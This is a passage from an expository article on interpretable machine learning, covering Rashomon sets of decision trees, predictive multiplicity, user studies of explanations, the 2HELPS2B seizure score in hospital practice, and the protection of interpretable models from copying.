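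Rule sets and risk scores show a similar pattern. In Phua's test, RIPPER's rules were less accurate than a decision tree, which was less accurate than an EBM. On the hospital tasks that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used, FasterRisk's scores did worse than logistic regression. The best-known exception is predicting re-arrest in Broward County, where three rules matched COMPAS and a random forest. Such results are most likely where the records contain little information about the outcome, because a complex model then has little more to learn.

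### Images and text

For images, Rudin and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021, writing that many techniques make models substantially more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. They cited work on prototype networks and concept bottleneck models. The published results for those models don't quite support the claim, because on the bird photographs both ProtoPNet (with newer underlying networks) and the joint concept model were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks.

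Such comparisons also keep the underlying network fixed, but someone who wants only accuracy can choose any network, so the interpretable model should be compared with the best network available. Prototype models can also improve with better networks, as PIP-Net did on birds. But on a broader set of objects, PIP-Net was still six points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, so a newer network does not eliminate the accuracy lost by using prototypes.

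Models also lose more accuracy as their explanations become stricter. PixPNet, for instance, was least accurate when each patch depended on only a small part of the photograph. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean that the explanation is loose.

Text classifiers with a concept layer came close to ordinary models in accuracy, but the gap is larger for general language models. Steerling-8B scored well below the best older open model of similar size, which is itself far less capable than the strongest current language models. Steerling-8B's smaller training budget explains part of the difference, but a user who chooses it today still gets the full drop in performance, and the model is only partly interpretable.

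### What a small difference means for decisions

A black box can also help people design an interpretable model. Yan (2026) did this to predict falls and related injuries, using the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland. Within a year, 8,489 of them (3.85%) had a fall or related injury. Yan set out to improve a Cox regression, which predicts how soon an event will happen by multiplying a baseline rate by the exponential of a weighted sum of features.

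Yan first trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest for time-to-event data. A post hoc method called SHAP then divided the forest's predictions among the features, and a program turned the results into recommendations for the Cox model. The recommendations were to drop 15 of the 59 candidate features, replace straight lines with curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and add four interactions, such as age with osteoporosis. The finished model doesn't include the forest, so using it doesn't require trusting an explanation of the forest.

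Yan measured accuracy with the C-index, which resembles the AUC. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk. On the fifth of patients kept for testing, the new model raised the C-index from 0.715 to 0.719, which means it put four more pairs in every thousand in the right order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.007, so the improvement is probably real.

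Clinics, however, use risk scores to select patients, not to rank pairs of them. Suppose a health service offers a fall-prevention programme to the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. If the scores of patients who fall and those who don't follow bell curves of equal width, we can use the AUC to estimate how many of the patients who will fall are offered the programme. Out of 100,000 patients, 3,850 will fall. A model with an AUC of 0.715 would include about 1,154 of them, and one with 0.719 about 1,175. If the programme prevented a quarter of its participants' falls, the better model would prevent about five more per 100,000 patients. This could justify a change that costs nothing to run, but would hardly justify replacing a model that doctors can check.

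On TabArena's classification datasets, TabPFN-3.5's error was about 14% lower than the EBM's. If the error is 1 − AUC, this is roughly the difference between AUCs of 0.871 and 0.850. By the same calculation as before, if one patient in ten is ill and a hospital can examine one in ten, TabPFN-3.5 would find about 502 of every 1,000 ill patients and the EBM about 463. A hospital that chose the EBM would need to expect its doctors to find the other 39 in some other way, for instance by correcting errors in the model.

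Accuracy also depends on calibration, not just ranking. When Yan repeated the analysis with all 409 available features, following the advice cut the Cox model from 423 parameters to 129, and the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, rose from 0.846 to 0.952. With a slope of 0.846, patients predicted to fall at four times the average rate actually fall at about 3.2 times the average, compared with about 3.7 times for a slope of 0.952. A doctor who offers treatment above a fixed level of risk would therefore treat fewer people by mistake with the smaller model.

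## Why can a simple model match a complex one?

On some datasets, a simple model can match a complex one because many different models fit the data about equally well, and some of them are simple. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder contradict one another. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Breiman worried that two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

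The effect is easy to see in loan records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained several kinds of model to predict who would default. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose:

| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit enquiries scrambled | Share of credit in use scrambled |
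| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The models rely on different facts, but their accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of one another. A seven-leaf decision tree, which GOSDT found in about eight seconds, is also about 72% accurate.

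### How close is "about equally well"?

The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. For a family of models F and a margin θ, it is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L is the training loss and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in the set divided by the number in F. For continuous families, such as linear models, volumes replace the counts.

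Sampling error can guide the choice of θ. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right, the standard error (roughly how much that figure would vary between random test sets) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A second model that scores 81% on a different 1,000 cases could easily be no better, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points.

Testing both models on the same cases usually gives a more precise comparison, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose only the rival is right on 20 cases and only the first model is right on 10. The difference is still one point, but its standard error is only about √(20 + 10) / 1,000, or 0.55 points. If those counts were 105 and 95, the difference would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.4 points. For a given difference in accuracy, two models are therefore harder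 to rank when their predictions differ more often. A small test can also miss a real difference, so a tie on one dataset is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than a tie across a large benchmark.

### If good models are common, some may be simple

Finding the best simple model can take a long search, so it helps to know first whether a good one exists. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) start with a complex family of models, such as boosted trees, that contains a simpler family, such as single trees. If good models make up enough of the complex family, and simple models are spread throughout it, some of the simple models should be good.

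The easiest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the complex family. If a fraction r of that family is good, the chance that none of m randomly chosen models is good is about (1 − r)ᵐ. With 100,000 simple models, that chance falls to 0.5% when r is only 0.0053%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random.

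A more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that the loss is smooth, so that similar models have similar losses. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. Each ball contains at least one simple model, and these models are all different because the balls don't overlap.

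A high Rashomon ratio does not by itself guarantee an accurate simple model, because a long, thin Rashomon set could fill much of the model space and still contain no simple model. Under the closeness condition, every good complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss. This includes the best complex model, so an accurate simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is small. A large set mainly increases the number of simple models to choose from.

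Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness condition reasonable for trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones that have not overfitted. But it fails for additive models when the outcome depends on feature combinations that these models cannot represent.

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public datasets with five methods: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They could not measure the Rashomon ratio across all five methods, so they estimated it for depth-seven trees by sampling 250,000 trees per training run and counting those within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five methods' training accuracies differed by at most about 5 points, and test accuracy was similar to training accuracy. They found no dataset where the ratio was large and the methods differed widely.

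Even the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ %. With ratios that small, the random-sample argument would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, far more than the number of depth-four trees possible with 20 features. The support for the theory therefore comes from the observed correlation, not from that calculation. A 5-point margin would also hide many of the differences that benchmarks are designed to detect.

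Several methods can also perform similarly when the Rashomon set is small. In distinguishing handwritten 4s from 9s, all five methods were accurate even though the Rashomon ratio was below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² %. Similar results therefore only suggest that the Rashomon set is large. Semenova and colleagues still recommend comparing several methods as a quick check before searching for a simple model.

### Why noise favours simple models

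In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why so many models are good by pointing to noise, the part of an outcome that the features cannot predict. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows in advance.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and random noise flips 20% of the labels. Its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. With 1,000 cases, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, so the training error becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation will choose a simpler family of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation favoured shallower CART trees.

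Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler family, because allowing deeper trees adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions and measured the same pattern in trees and linear models on 19 datasets. The larger share makes an even simpler family more likely to contain a good model too.

Noise also narrows the differences between models. In the example, a second model with an error of 15% would rise to 29%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 5 points to 3. With a margin of 4 points, the second model would now belong to the Rashomon set. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

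The weakest part of the argument is its use of the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one. The ratio can rise because the analyst has excluded complex models, including good ones, so a higher ratio does not show that the remaining models are as accurate as those excluded. Only the cross-validation can show that. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

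The argument also depends on the amount of data. They prove a limit on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error, and its main term is

√[ (2σ²/n) · log(|R|/δ) ]

where σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the good models, n the number of cases, |R| the number of good models and δ the allowed chance that the limit fails. Doubling the variance has the same effect on this term as halving the data. A large enough dataset can therefore support a complex model even when the outcomes are noisy.

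There are also ways to limit overfitting without simplifying the model. Random forests average many trees, and pretrained models such as TabPFN use patterns learned from other datasets, which may partly explain why they lead the tabular benchmarks.

The noise argument does not apply when a complicated rule determines the labels exactly, as in much clean image recognition. Rudin and colleagues therefore exempt models that are 100% accurate from their call for interpretable models, citing lesion detection in medical images as an example. They add that clean data can also have many good models if the classes are far apart, as with handwritten digits, because almost any method can separate them. This is compatible with the tiny ratio for 4s and 9s, because a family can contain a good model even if nearly all its members are bad.

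A black box normally gives the same output for the same input, so imitating it is a task without noise. A short tree may therefore predict loan defaults as accurately as a black box and still copy it poorly. This is a reason to train simple models on real outcomes instead of using them as surrogates.

### Listing every good tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, modified GOSDT to return all the good trees instead of one. Their program, TreeFARMS, first finds the best score, including leaf penalties. If that score is 0.200 and the user allows scores up to 10% higher, the threshold is 0.220. TreeFARMS then searches again and discards a partial tree only if its lower bound is above 0.220. A partial tree with a bound of 0.210 cannot lead to the best tree, but it may lead to a good one, so the program keeps it.

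TreeFARMS stores subtrees and records which ones fit together, because storing every tree separately would soon fill the computer's memory. If a question has 1,000 possible subtrees on each side, and every pairing is good enough, 2,000 stored subtrees represent a million trees.

Listing all the good trees took about 3 seconds for the COMPAS data, 46 for Monk 2 and 270 for a survey about bar coupons. Monk 2 had about 100 million good trees, but a method that samples trees at random found only 488 different ones in the same 46 seconds. With a smaller leaf penalty and a wider margin, the COMPAS data had about 10¹² good trees, which is too many to list, but users can draw a random sample from them.

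TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on larger problems. PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by replacing the exact bounds with quick estimates. Suppose a tree's loss, which is the sum of its errors and leaf penalties, can be at most 220. For each possible first question, a fast method based on LicketySPLIT estimates the loss of a reasonable subtree for each answer. If the estimates are 90 for the left subtree and 100 for the right, the total of 190 is within the limit, so PRAXIS explores the question further and allows the left subtree a loss of up to 220 − 100 = 120. If it then finds a right subtree with a loss of 95, it raises the limit on the left to 125 and searches there again.

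PRAXIS returns only trees within the budget, but it misses some good trees when the fast method overestimates a branch's objective value. Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with TreeFARMS and SORTeD, a newer exact method, on trees of depth up to five, with a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a margin of 3%. A dash means the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
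| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 65 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | – | 18 hours |
| Customers leaving | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | – | 34 hours |
| Particle physics | 11 million | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – |

On 22 datasets with an exact list of the good trees, PRAXIS recovered an average of 98.4% to 100% of them. With a leaf penalty of 0.02, it recovered all of them on 20 of the 22 datasets. Its recovery rate on the particle-physics data is unknown because neither exact method could finish.

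### Choosing a tree and checking which features matter

With a full list of good trees, a user can apply a new requirement without running another search. A court that wants similar false positive rates for two groups can compute the gap for every tree and choose the tree with the smallest gap. Doctors can reject a tree that makes no medical sense and look for another without first expressing their objection as a formula. TimberTrek, an interactive viewer, lets users browse 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data.

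An auditor could also use the list to check a company's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate. If the complete list contains no fairer tree, the claim is true for trees of that size built from those features, though another kind of model might still be fairer. The fairest of millions of trees may look fair on the training data only by luck, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

The list also shows whether a feature matters in every good tree or only in some. Xin and colleagues scrambled each feature, measured the effect on every good tree, and recorded the smallest and largest effects. In the survey about bar coupons, how often people already went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees, but this is a weaker finding because other good trees might not need them.

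A feature that some good trees ignore may still carry essential information. If two features are duplicates, some good trees will use only the first and others only the second. Each feature's smallest effect across the good trees is then zero, even if every good tree needs one of the two. The few trees that PRAXIS misses could also matter, because one of them might be the only good tree that ignores a certain feature.

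Researchers who distrust some of their records can also use the list. Xin and colleagues proved that the best tree after removing a share s of the cases is still in the original list, provided the margin is at least 2s divided by the original best score. If that score is 0.20, a margin of 10% is enough when any 1% of the cases are removed.

### When equally good models disagree about a person

Having many good models to choose from also raises an objection. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the first. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how to benefit from this choice while still justifying the model chosen. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which models disagreed most near the boundary between yes and no, and the disagreement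 disproportionately affected people from minority groups.

The noise that helps simple models match complex ones also allows more disagreement among good models. Two yes-or-no models that are each wrong on 5% of cases can disagree on at most 10% of them, while two that are each wrong on 30% can disagree on up to 60%. In the 2023 experiments with added noise, average disagreement among the good trees rose on most of the 12 datasets. Disagreement may therefore be most common in fields such as criminal justice and lending, where the noise argument for simple models is also strongest.

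A clear reason from one model can mislead. With the FICO data, the logistic regression might refuse an applicant mainly for using too much of their available credit. The additive model hardly depends on that feature, and might refuse the same applicant because of recent credit enquiries. Each reason would correctly explain its model's decision, but the applicant would be wrong to take either as the lender's only possible reason.

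Black boxes have the same problem. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which changing only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) could dramatically change a model's behaviour. The objection therefore doesn't favour black boxes, whose users would find it harder to notice that the reasons for their predictions had changed.

The problem is less serious for a person when more of the good models agree about them. Suppose there are 1,000 good trees and 990 of them classify a defendant as low risk. Two trees chosen at random have about a 98% chance of agreeing about that defendant, compared with about 50% if the trees are split 500 to 500. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that this agreement matters more than the number of good models, and that disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case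 analysis suggests.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person. Since all the good models can be listed exactly for only a few kinds of model, the method trains many models on resampled data with different settings and keeps the accurate ones. A lender could use such a measure to send contested applications to a human reviewer. Averaging the predictions of all the good models would also make the result less arbitrary, but nobody could follow the average, which is also true of averaged Bayesian Rule Lists.

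Another response is to look for a decision that is acceptable under every good tree. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, did this for restaurant orders under uncertain demand. Their orders reduced the average cost in the worst 10% of cases by 8.3% compared with orders based on the single best tree, with no significant change in the overall average. A restaurant can compromise by ordering a little more or less, but a judge who must either release or detain someone cannot. If the good models disagree about that person, the judge needs another reason to prefer one of them, because accuracy alone cannot justify the choice, as Vidal and Ferry point out.

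## Do people understand these models and decide better with them?

A reason to choose one model over others that are equally accurate would be that people make better decisions with it. Designers of interpretable models often assume that readability leads to better decisions, but few people had tested this when Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, and formally published the results in 2021 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

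### Guessing apartment prices

The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same facts about the same apartments and received the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

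For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. Even people who saw no weights guessed the model's predictions better than those who could see all eight weights.

Understanding the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. But participants who could see how a two-feature model worked followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

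The researchers also tested whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth of the originals, gave the same result.

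In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

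Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. In the last experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference when both groups got the warning. This supports the explanation, although nobody directly measured what people paid attention to.

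The participants were laypeople using an unfamiliar model, so doctors who use the same score every week may behave differently. The experiments also tested people only on judging one case at a time. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. Visible weights may therefore be more useful to someone who checks a model before release than to someone who makes a quick decision with it.

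### What makes rules slow to read

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which details designers should cut if too much detail distracts people. They used rule sets about the meals and medicines that suit imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and met their other criteria. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether one would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

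The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of times each condition appeared and the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each additional line added about one second. Repeated conditions made no clear difference. Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine.

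People took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they were needed, by 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the meal version. The concepts were arbitrary, however, and a doctor who already knows what "high blood pressure" means may not be slowed as much. The result still suggests that the number of rules or leaves, which most of the training methods penalize, measures only part of what makes a model hard to follow.

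None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did matter. People made more mistakes, and in most of the experiments were slowest, when they had to say whether changing a fact would change the outcome, which is what a refused loan applicant is most likely to ask.

### Data scientists and planted errors

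Experts can misread models too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model from InterpretML, and the other five had LightGBM, a boosted-tree black box, with post hoc explanations from SHAP.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted income jump at exactly that age. Chang and colleagues had found the same kind of fault in an EBM's curve for lung function. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. One who used the additive model noticed it but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one of the 11 noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal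 Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

People can miss a fault even when a readable curve shows it clearly. Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and some used the plots to justify suspicious patterns instead of investigating them.

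Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The survey compared an interpretable additive model with a post hoc explanation of a black box that was about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904 on test data). People with the additive model read the plots more accurately, felt more confident about them and reported less mental effort. Some of the researchers, including Nori, had helped develop InterpretML, but the team had preregistered the comparisons.

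The researchers swapped the feature names for about half of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, and among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. But few people in any group wrote down a specific suspicion, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready to deploy.

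### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image classifiers for *HIVE*, with 50 people in each. They tested the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and BagNet, an interpretable network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. They also tested GradCAM, a post hoc method that draws a heat map over the parts of an image that influenced a black box's prediction.

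In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing among the four species would be right 25% of the time.

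| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. If a model is right 80% of the time and a user finds ProtoPNet's explanation convincing, the chance that the prediction is right rises only to about 85%. With ProtoTree, it rises to 81%.

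The interpretable models had no consistent advantage over the heat maps. People believed the fewest wrong predictions when they saw ProtoPNet's explanations. But when the model was right, they were best at picking the correct species out of four with GradCAM's heat maps. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM picked correctly 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues didn't run the four-species test on wrong predictions from the two prototype models.

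Part of the difficulty was that people's judgments of which patches looked alike differed from the networks' similarity scores. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores. The tree structure was not the obstacle, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not reflect how these models decide. HIVE showed the prototypes separately for each class and hid the similarity scores, which ProtoPNet adds up to reach its decision. Kim and colleagues had also shortened ProtoTree to its last two questions because the full model overwhelmed people in trials. Showing the scores would probably help users work out which species the network preferred, but it would not help them judge whether two patches really match, which they need to know to catch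 a mistake.

Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses such as driving, where believing a wrong prediction would do more harm.

### A seizure score for hospital patients

These experiments used online volunteers and data scientists, but hospitals have adopted some interpretable models for real decisions. One is 2HELPS2B, which scores hospital patients' risk of seizures. Many of these seizures cause no visible convulsions, so doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Continuous recording requires equipment and trained staff that may be in short supply, and the score helps doctors decide when they can safely stop recording.

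RiskSLIM, the exact method for learning whole-number scores, produced 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, list its items:

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second), other than slow waves across the whole brain | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves (epileptiform discharges) | 1 |
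| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Additional fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those one-sided or two-sided patterns | 1 |
| Past epilepsy or a suspected recent seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizure activity | 2 |

Only one item comes from the patient's history, and the rest come from the EEG. A patient with past epilepsy and repeating discharges on one side of the brain at 2.5 hertz scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which corresponds to a 50% risk. The printed risks follow the formula

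risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at five US centres and one in Brussels, 471 of whom had a seizure during monitoring:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Seizures in the original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
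| Seizures in the new data | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. This test somewhat overstates how well the score predicts seizures, because the researchers calculated the score from the whole recording, including anything that appeared after a seizure had begun.

A more realistic test used only the first hour and left out patients who had already had a seizure by then. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients with a score of 0, 12.0% of those with a score of 1 and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. Struck and colleagues used seizure times from two of the hospitals to work out how long monitoring must last before the remaining risk falls below 5%. They recommended one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher scores.

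### What happened when hospitals used it

In January 2025, a hospital system in Texas began adding the score and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the two months before this change with the four months after it, among patients who scored 0 to 2 and had no seizures. They called these patients low-risk, although Struck and colleagues had classed a score of 2 as high-risk.

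| Score | Average hours before | Average hours after | Recommended hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction, which matches the fall from December, the month with the longest average, to February, the month with the shortest. The average over all the patients in the table fell by less, from about 26.6 hours to 22.6, or 15%. A before-and-after study also can't rule out other causes, such as the reminders that staff received during the project.

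Doctors moved towards the recommendations but remained far from them, especially for patients with a score of 0. Some had good reasons. Many of the patients with long recordings had suffered cardiac arrest, and doctors may have kept recording to judge their chances of recovery. Struck and colleagues had excluded cardiac arrest patients from their validation.

No patient with a score of 2 or less had a seizure during monitoring, which Valaparla and colleagues took as evidence that shorter monitoring was safe. But according to the score's risk table, about 16 of the 101 patients in the later group should have had one. Chance can hardly explain such a large gap. The printed risks may be too high for this hospital's patients, the EEG readers may have scored differently, or the monitoring may have ended before some seizures occurred. Nobody reported visible seizures in these patients later in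 their stay, but a seizure without convulsions could have gone unnoticed.

Other hospitals report similar reductions in monitoring. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* describes an intensive care unit where the doctor in charge and the EEG specialist discussed the score every day. Among 235 patients, monitoring time fell at every risk level, and the drop was significant for low-risk patients. In VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score*, the neurologist Clio Rubinos reported that the University of North Carolina had cut monitoring hours for low-risk patients without detecting fewer seizures.

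Researchers have also begun to test the score on outcomes other than seizures. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates it to whether critically ill patients regain consciousness and whether they die in hospital. The printed probabilities apply only to seizures, so a doctor could not use them for either outcome.

### The missing comparison

The hospital studies compare having a score with not having one, so they can't show whether the score's readability made any difference. A black box that printed the same risks in the same reports might have shortened monitoring just as much. In the apartment experiments, all four groups with a model predicted the prices of ordinary apartments better than the group without one, whether or not they could see how the model worked.

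Separating the two effects would take a trial that randomly assigns patients or hospitals to either an interpretable model or an equally accurate black box, then compares patients' outcomes. None of the studies described here did this. Such a trial would have to be large. If doctors missed seizures in 3% of patients with one model and 2% with the other, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

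A trial of this kind could also test the benefits interpretable models are supposed to have in practice, by recording how often doctors overrule each model, whether they are right to, and whether they notice when someone has entered an item incorrectly. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights made people worse at overruling a mistake, while a plain warning helped. A fair trial should therefore offer the same warnings with both models.

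### Duties to explain and reasons for secrecy

People affected by a decision may also want to understand the model behind it, and the law gives some of them a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, quote a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that every refused applicant has a right to a specific explanation, even if the lender uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. They interpret the law as requiring completely faithful explanations. As quoted, both legal duties concern what the person must be told and don't require a particular type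 of model.

A company may want to keep its interpretable model secret because a competitor could copy a short rule list after seeing it once, erasing any advantage the company gained by developing it. Even if the company publishes only its decisions, an attacker can submit made-up applications and train a copy on the answers. Faithful explanations make this easier because each one reveals the decision for a whole group of people. Zhong and colleagues worry that companies will therefore stay with black boxes and unfaithful explanations.

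Their proposed solution, Faithful Defense, gives each refused applicant a true explanation that reveals as little as possible. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, and a 19-year-old without a job applies. Stating the rule would reveal the decision for all 500 past applicants with such incomes. If 200 of them had no job and 60 were aged 20 or under, the program adds the condition that covers fewer people and reports "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under". In general, it solves

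minimise (number of past applicants who meet the rule and all the added conditions), with at most l added conditions

where the applicant must meet every added condition. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the program repeats it, so the attacker learns nothing new. Zhong and colleagues found that this protected models well against three kinds of attack, but they aim only to slow attackers down, because enough queries will eventually produce an accurate copy.

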